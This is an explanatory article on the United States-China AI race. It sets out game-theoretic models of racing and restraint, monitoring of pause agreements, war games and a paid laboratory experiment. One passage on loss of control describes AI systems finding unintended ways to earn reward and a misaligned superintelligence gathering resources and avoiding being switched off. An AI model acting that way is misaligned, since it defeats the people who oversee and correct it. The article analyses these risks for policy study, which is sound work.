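# The AI race between the United States and China, and whether cheaper models or safety agreements could prevent it

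## What an AI race is and why it might end badly

An AI race is a competition in which each side speeds up its development of artificial intelligence mainly because it fears that the other will reach a certain level of capability first. Some people take that level to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Others take it to be superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. The phrase most often refers to the United States and China, the two countries at the forefront of the technology. Many researchers argue that such a race gives both countries reason to give up caution for speed, and that a mistake could harm everyone, including the winner.

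*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines an actor as racing when the wish to reach AGI before anyone else is the main reason for its decisions on advanced AI. A race also needs a goal state, which competition over GDP, for example, lacks. The paper identifies the goal of an AGI race as what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its owner complete world domination. Ordinary commercial competition has no such end point. AI companies work for profit, and *AI and Arms Races*, from the think tank the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), names revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of their success. A company that falls behind loses customers but can try again with its next product, whereas a government that believes its rival is about to gain permanent military dominance does not expect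 another chance to catch up.

A military arms race is a closer comparison, but still a loose one. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires two comparable powers to each raise military spending by more than 10 per cent a year because of the other, when 4 or 5 per cent is normal. Military AI was too small to qualify, at about $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, or 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is old, and the definition would miss a race to superintelligence anyway, because private companies make most of the investment and little of it goes into weapons. The article rejects the arms race label but accepts that fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing.

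### The actors and their vocabulary

The American government openly talks of a race. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's safety reporting rules soon after taking office, and six months later the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race" (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), both parties believe that the United States must not lose, and that no regulation should therefore hamper its ability to outcompete China. China's intentions are less clear. Xi Jinping called in 2018 for China to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, but the leadership debates policy in private, and some scholars doubt that China is racing at all.

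American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax build the models, and they also compete with companies in their own country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the AGI race in practice is between mostly American companies. If that is right, a deal between the two governments would leave part of the pressure to race in place unless it also bound each country's own companies.

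Above all, these companies need compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Some developers keep their models' trained parameters secret and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic has accused all three of the Chinese companies above of doing this. Commoditisation happens when many suppliers come to offer models of similar ability at prices near cost, so that customers can easily switch between them. Verification, a term from arms control, is how one party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it.

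### Why governments might race against their own interest

Two governments can end up racing even if neither wants to attack the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis attributed this in 1978 to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states respond, and both sides may finish worse off than they began. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of Germany, whose interest in chemical weapons in the First World War came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much. Arbel and Tokson warn that Americans who declare an AI race may cause one, because each round of investment looks to the other side like evidence of aggressive intent.

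Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes the problem more precise. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND research organisation in 1950, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives nuclear weapons as the classic case. Suppose building them costs 1, and a country that gets them first can take 2 from its rival. A country that builds alone gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, neither gains an advantage and each loses 1.

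Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma to represent the view of those who support racing, and as a stag hunt to represent their own. The stag hunt is named after hunters who catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Higher numbers mean better outcomes, and only their ranking matters.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
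| One races, the other holds back | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing if its rival holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and also if its rival races (2 rather than 0). Both therefore race, and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. In the stag hunt, a country still does better by racing if its rival races (1 rather than 0), but it does better by holding back if its rival holds back (5 rather than 3). Mutual restraint is therefore stable once both sides reach it, but so is a mutual race.

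The two columns differ because of three judgements by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They lower the value of a mutual race because of its catastrophic risks, lower the value of racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation would bring its own benefits. These judgements are not measurements, so someone who is confident that the winner takes everything could change the value of racing alone from 3 to 6, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

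A small model from RAND reduces the disagreement to one inequality. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let each country choose between a normal and a hurried programme. Building AGI first is worth W, coming second is worth L, and both countries suffer damage c if either hurries. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of winning, but a country at normal pace beats a hurried rival with probability x, which is less than one half. Hurrying alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(W − L) and causes damage c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds c, and mutual restraint becomes stable if c exceeds the gain. The model assumes that one hurried programme causes all the damage, so a country whose rival hurries always does best to hurry too. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies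 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds shared risks to a different model and also finds that they could make cooperation possible.

In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on whether it believes the other will hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma. They argue that neither side needs to be nearly certain, and that the worse a mutual race would be, the less confidence each side needs. With the numbers in the table, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival does the same is above one in three. But that threshold is sensitive to the score of 0 for holding back alone. A government that expects to be subjugated in that case might score it at −10, which would raise the threshold to about 85 per cent.

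### The argument in six steps

The case that a race makes catastrophe more likely runs as follows.

1. The prize seems large: whoever builds superintelligence first may gain lasting military and economic dominance.
2. Safety work costs time, because testing a system and learning to control it takes people, compute and months that could go into a more capable one.
3. Each side fears losing the race more than it fears an accident.
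4. Each side therefore cuts its safety work to keep up.
5. An accident with so powerful a system would harm everyone, whoever caused it.
6. A race therefore raises the danger for all, including the side that wins.

Critics have most strongly disputed the size of the prize. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and said little about its methods, but DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a small lead may have little military value, since a country might need AI fifteen levels above its rival's rather than one. The main reply is that AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a large one. But the argument only requires that the prize seem large, because governments can race for a prize that doesn't exist.

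Researchers disagree about whether faster AI development harms safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they learn less about how to control it. Supporters of speed answer that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slower development also means slower safety research. This is a fair point about technical work, but a weaker one about legislation and agreements with China, which take time however good the models are.

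Officials in Washington fear defeat more than accidents. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend. This preference can be rational. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If the United States regards Chinese domination as at least as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence.

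Whether fear of losing then leads to less safety work depends partly on institutions. Armed forces want equipment that works and companies want to avoid lawsuits, but time pressure can override both motives. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* recounts that the American V-22 Osprey aircraft went through only 33 of 103 planned tests for one aerodynamic hazard because of schedule pressure, and that a crash caused by that hazard killed 19 service members in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Competition with a rival superpower could presumably have the same effect, though one aircraft is thin evidence about AI laboratories.

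### Three kinds of bad transition

A bad transition is one in which the arrival of very powerful AI leads to loss of human control, war between major powers, or extreme concentration of power. These outcomes would come about in different ways, and there are stronger reasons to expect some than others.

Loss of control would result from a failure of alignment. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would also have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing would make this failure more likely by shortening the time for alignment research and drawing money and staff away from it. Racing would also encourage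 secrecy and make joint safety research with the rival harder. With several contestants, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for all. The likelihood of such a failure remains a matter of opinion. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Without relying on such an estimate, Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if capabilities improved too fast for rivals to respond, and that at that speed its makers would have the least time to learn to control it.

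War could come from an attempt to stop the race. A nuclear power that believed its rival's superintelligence would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless might attack the rival's data centres or chip factories first. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a point of friction. Rendall and colleagues also see less dramatic routes to war. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so each side may overrate its chances. They are sceptical about a deliberate first strike, because most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. But a government would race for superintelligence only if it took the idea seriously, and a rival that took it equally seriously would be tempted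 to attack.

An AI race could lead to an extreme concentration of power even without an accident or a war. Katzke and Futerman point out that the company, project leader or security agency in control of a superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over citizens at home as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. Racing makes this worse because a hurried, secret project leaves no room for public debate or for new checks on those who run it. An American victory might then destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

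Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers differently, into defeat by the rival, war and loss of control. They mention only briefly that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Defeat by a rival also concentrates power, but in foreign hands, and it is the danger that supporters of racing have in mind. Leaving concentration of power at home off the list makes winning look safer than it is.

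Two remedies address different steps of the argument. The first is to make capable models cheap and available to everyone, which might reduce the advantage of winning so much that neither government would need to fear coming second. The second is for the United States and China to agree on limits that each could check, though it is unclear whether either would trust the other enough to slow down.

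## Mathematical models of racing and restraint

Games in which each country chooses to race or hold back can show whether a race will start, but not how dangerous it will be or how the danger changes when one side pulls ahead or learns what the other is doing. Researchers have built more detailed models to answer those questions. In these models, a smaller advantage for the winner consistently lowers the risk, but the results conflict on whether rivals should know each other's progress.

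### How a lead buys safety

Much of the later work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

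Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the winner's advantage, called enmity in the model. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that enmity can be high even without hatred, because the technology is so powerful that losing would endanger a state's security.

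Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. A lead of 1 would equal everything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The leader picks a safety level s, and the laggard then has two options. It can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. Or it can overtake, for which it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning at that level is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking pays if

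s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the laggard to overtake. It therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, or at 1 if that ratio exceeds 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 per cent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution. Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity, but a policy may well change both. If a government increases its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but frightens its rival enough to raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Cheap, widely available models could shrink both the lead and the enmity, and the result would then depend on which shrank proportionally more.

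### More teams and more information

The full model has n teams, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team gains by taking fewer safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues find that the equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its own safety level, depends on what the teams know.

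In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win taken from a rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But with n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so safety falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with a larger µ.

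The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with µ = 2 and the highest enmity, e = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk whenever capabilities are either unknown to every team or public. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk at high values of µ, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) extends this kind of model to the structure of the AI industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a more fragmented industry devotes more of a fixed stock of resources to speed. Above a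 critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about the teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often. There are exceptions, such as at µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, where two teams that know both capabilities run a 67 per cent risk, compared with 78 per cent if each knows only its own. The race is always safest when no team knows any capability, including its own, although no policy could bring this about. That fairly described AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was, but companies now measure their models'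 progress constantly.

### When a pause serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace the sliding scale of safety with the choice that a government would face over a moratorium on superintelligence. Two countries either pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins. Four variables decide what they do:

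- The lead, Δ, is the front-runner's advantage in capability.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is the harm that a catastrophe does to each country, measured against the value of a safe win.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker side wins.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both sides. The main change from the older model is that a catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. A country that races while the other pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. Its chance of winning is then 1/(1 + exp(−a/σ)), where a is its total advantage and exp is the exponential function.

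If two equal countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A country that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time, but the risk of catastrophe reduces the value of each win to 0.85 − 0.15C. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if C is at least about 1.6, meaning that the gap between defeat and catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Pausing while the rival races is harder to justify, because the rival will probably win and expose both countries to the risk anyway. It is the better choice only when C is above 8.9.

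These thresholds divide the values of C into what the paper calls strategic worlds. In Preemption, where C is below 1.6, both countries race whatever they think of the danger. In Trust, where C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are again in a stag hunt, and each will pause if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, where C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that fears defeat as much as extinction, which gives it a C of 0 and places it in Preemption.

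Changing the other variables moves the thresholds for two equal countries as follows.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | A country pauses even alone if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier because each country gains less by cheating and loses less if the other cheats. More uncertainty has the same effect because racing improves a country's chance of winning by less. At σ = 0.2, a country that races alone wins only 68 per cent of the time instead of 82. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but their formula doesn't quite support this, since one of the two countries always wins. In the formula, σ measures luck in the contest. The result is therefore that rivals cut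 fewer corners when doing so is unlikely to settle the race, and we can infer little from it about how they would behave if they doubted that there was a prize.

The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one country is ahead. With a lead of 0.2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader will pause even if its rival races once C, the cost of catastrophe, is above about 1.4, because it is likely to win anyway. The laggard will not join the pause until C reaches 3.6, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races, and the overall risk of catastrophe is just under 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when both race. A lead therefore lowers the danger here too, but it more than doubles the value of C at which both countries would agree to stop.

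*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and decide when to use it. The laggard waits until it has caught up if hostility is moderate or if it is weak. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it risks using technology it does not yet understand, and the danger falls once it catches up. Lengthening the leader's lead therefore reduces the danger only if the lead becomes long enough for the laggard to give up.

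Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety technology can backfire. If a powerful but dangerous system becomes somewhat safer, a state that had been using a weaker one may switch to it, and the total risk may rise. Economists call this risk compensation. Reducing enmity, by contrast, never makes the race more dangerous in their model.

### Keeping pace with safety work

Governments and companies can adjust their decisions as a race continues. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers that can change their speed at any moment, within a range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The developers are profit-maximising companies, like those that called for a slowdown in 2026, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

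A safety threshold advances alongside the two companies at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. It represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, a disaster can strike at a rate λ, called the hazard, and would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Investors discount future profits at rate r. Pacing means that both companies advance along the threshold at speed g.

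The case in which λ is constant above the threshold shows how the model works. If both companies pace, their profits grow at g(α − β), and each company is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) per unit of current profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the chance of disaster acts like extra discounting, so each is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth more if λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β).

A second comparison concerns a company that is slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. By dropping to speed g it gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth and avoids the hazard λ until the rival catches up. If λ exceeds (1 − g)α, slowing down pays even against such a rival, and permanent racing stops being stable. There are therefore three regions:

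1. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race and cannot sustain pacing.
2. If λ is between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable.
3. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

If the hazard grows as capabilities move further beyond the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the growing hazard.

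Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and an effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. Each company is worth 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both prefer pacing. But a company with a lead of 0.1 ends up with 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it will slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same once they are level.

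Faster safety work makes restraint easier. With g = 0.9 the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so even a modest hazard would rule out permanent racing. With g = 0.1 they rise to 0.9 and 1.8.

In the first region, both companies race because they do better that way, not because they are trapped. A disaster would cost them only their future profits, while the rest of society would bear the other losses. This weakens the hope that companies will slow down by themselves. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to pace if they took those other losses into account. Otherwise, a regulator would have to make them do so.

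Pacing also becomes harder the longer companies wait. Systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, and pausing reduces growth. In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced companies would pause to let safety work catch up only if they were less than about 0.06 beyond the threshold. Otherwise, they would keep racing.

Hidden progress also makes pacing harder. Suppose a company keeps a new model internal for a time L before releasing it, and its rival learns of the model only at release. A company that breaks the pace can race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if its rival then starts racing too. Pacing fails in the first region however short the lag, survives only short lags between the cutoffs, and survives any lag above the upper cutoff. With the numbers above, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about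 0.6 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models, follow their internal progress.

### Whether it helps to know a rival's progress

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams are safer if they know less about each other, while Fudenberg and Koh want companies to reveal more. Both results are correct for their own models, which differ in what a team can do with the information.

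In the older model, each team chooses its safety level once. A team that knows its rival's capability can tell how close the race is and, if it is close, how many precautions it must drop. Because it chooses only once, it cannot promise to slow down if its rival does, or punish a rival that speeds up. In the newer model, both are possible. Each company slows down as long as the other does and races after any breach, but this threat works only if breaches soon become visible. Publishing league tables of capability could therefore be harmful when neither side has agreed to limits, because it intensifies the race, but essential when both have, because their agreement depends on seeing breaches.

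Even without an agreement, information can make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the single choice but let the weaker side sometimes win. In their model, a high decisiveness, m, means that a small advantage almost guarantees victory. As m approaches infinity, the model returns to the rule that the leader's safety equals the lead divided by the enmity. At lower values, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut corners on safety. In one simulation, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Decisiveness is the inverse of σ in the model by Roussel and colleagues, so their two settings for σ, 0.1 and 0.2, correspond to m values of 10 and 5, on either side of that threshold.

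Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, intensified competition by showing publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, made it a priority again. These cases show that information changes how hard states compete. They are weaker evidence about safety, since neither race led to a shared disaster.

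Transparency can backfire even when the aim is to stop racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that cannot restart once they have stopped, and that learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. If the delay is long, a company that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, so endless racing can sustain itself. Shortening the delay eventually solves this problem, but may first create another. When each company is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, a short delay means it loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping early becomes stable again only when the delay is shorter still. If confidence is very low, every outcome is a race to disaster.

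Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because about four fifths of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries' compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme could move faster each year. Two years into the pause, the follower would need less than six months to catch up.

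In this example, an agreement is worth the cost of monitoring only if a country has at least about seven months to respond. Cooperation remains possible for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Gan presents these figures as illustrations because they rest on assumed values for each country's gains and losses. An agreement that freezes capabilities but lets compute grow becomes harder to enforce over time, and this conclusion depends much less on the assumed values.

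### How far the assumptions hold

All these results assume only a few players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models two equal players, defends this as a fair picture of the American–Chinese race but accepts that companies and smaller states may be players too. In the example with µ = 2 and public capabilities, the risk rises from 42 per cent with two teams to 67 per cent with five. If five companies are really racing, a government could reduce the danger by merging or strictly coordinating its own companies, even before it agreed anything with the other side. The comparison is rough, because the model gives all teams the same enmity, and two American companies presumably fear each other's success less than either fears China's.

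A country is also not a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues observe that an American president faces an election every four years, which favours policies with quick returns even if a pause would serve the country better in the long run. Even if a model of national self-interest shows that a pause would be rational, the people in office may not choose it.

A more serious weakness is that the players know how dangerous racing is. In the example by Fudenberg and Koh, both companies know that the hazard is 0.9. If one instead believed it was 0.4, which is below the lower cutoff, that company would rather race than pace, whatever the other believed. An agreement would then depend on the less worried side, and evidence that changed its mind would help more than further evidence for the side already convinced.

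The 15 per cent risk in the moratorium model is open to the same objection. Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If racing carried a risk of only 5 per cent, a mutual pause between equal countries would need a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6, even though the model assumes that taking a smaller risk also gains less speed. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing the Biden administration's safety order of October 2023 and the safety institutes that several countries founded soon afterwards. President Trump has since rescinded that order, so the trend among governments is less clear than the one among researchers.

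The speed of safety work is also fixed in the pacing model. If supporters of speed are right that safety research depends on more capable models, slower development would slow safety work too, and pacing would achieve less than the calculation suggests.

Finally, in these models a disaster harms everyone and both sides fear it equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the risk rises if one government minds a disaster less, as they suspect autocracies do, partly because that government is more reckless and partly because its rival takes fewer precautions in response. They also drop the assumption that only the winner's technology can cause the disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness, and both invest less in safety. This seems more realistic for AI, since a laboratory in second place can also lose control of its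 system.

The idea of a shared disaster fits losing control of a superintelligence well, but it fits a domestic seizure of power much less well, because the leaders who would gain from one help decide whether to race. The models would classify such a seizure as a safe win.

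## What war games, experiments and company decisions show

The players in the formal models know the odds and act on them, but real officials and executives have to guess how dangerous the technology is and what their rival is doing. War games, paid experiments and the record of companies and governments give some idea of how they behave. The evidence fits the prediction that a careless rival makes others careless, but much of it concerns competition between companies rather than between the United States and China.

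### War games

In a war game, people play decision-makers in a crisis, and the organizers record what they do. Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI development, usually has four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The teams compete for researchers, computing power and data. The game's facilitators had run it 43 times over four years by 2024.

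In most games the companies began to race each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful systems. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

The designers built the game around race-like conditions and want it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the teams' racing is unsurprising. The companies' double talk and the governments' use of force are more informative, because the players chose them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over AI research, and these games are a reason to take the possibility a little more seriously. But players lose nothing if their simulated world ends, and facilitators decide what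 each move achieves, so role-play can show that a sequence of decisions is plausible but not how likely it is.

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants advise the American president. According to Girven, who works on the series, there were 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios. The scenario closest to an AI race is Two Moonshots, which had been run six times when *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) described it. Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then hear that a leading American company claims to have already reached AGI and wants government support.

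Participants' preferred policies depended on how much they thought the winner would gain and how seriously they took the risk of catastrophe, much as the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues would predict. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage over the other wanted an aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who feared falling behind more than a threat to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who gave more weight to safety would have accepted a smaller lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

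Nobody played China in the exercise, and its crash programme was scripted, so the results show how Americans might respond to a race but not whether the two countries would start one. Participants also had to judge whether China's timetable and the company's claim were credible, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. The United States overestimated Soviet missile numbers in the late 1950s, and a similar mistake about AGI could start a race against a programme that barely exists.

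*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the RAND series, describes ten sessions in which 119 participants faced a pandemic from an AI-generated virus. Because the scenario involves an accidental release, the sessions mainly tested crisis management rather than the decision to race.

*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a July 2026 game that treated AI as a weapon rather than as a prize. The game was set during a Taiwan crisis in 2027. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the United States, and an AI agent played China. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets and won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

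The agent first focused on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days, then moved to logistics software that the American team had left exposed. CSIS concludes that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively, but the game had no Chinese planners to compare it with, and an agent that has learned from past attacks will naturally attack. The game does suggest one reason for each country to fear the other's AI, since a delay of a few days could matter if the United States were moving forces to Taiwan.

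*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, calls for an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also advises the US government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. If a country could do that quickly, it would lose less by coming second, and the models predict that restraint would then be easier. Preparations to stop China by force would have the opposite effect, because they would give Beijing more reason to hurry.

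### A laboratory race with paid volunteers

Experiments let researchers change one feature of a race and keep the rest the same. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. The main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

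Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, and tied players split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

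The table compares the average earnings in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules, with what people chose from the second round on.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Points each if both always choose Safe | Points each if both always choose Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Players in the two riskier groups chose Unsafe more than half the time, though they would have done far better if both had always chosen Safe. This is partly because the rules let a player win the whole prize with a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds if the rival always chooses Safe. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that one choice carries a risk of less than 7 per cent and raises average earnings from 59 points to about 103. Small breaches are therefore very tempting even when all-out racing is ruinous, and an agreement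 between real developers might face the same problem.

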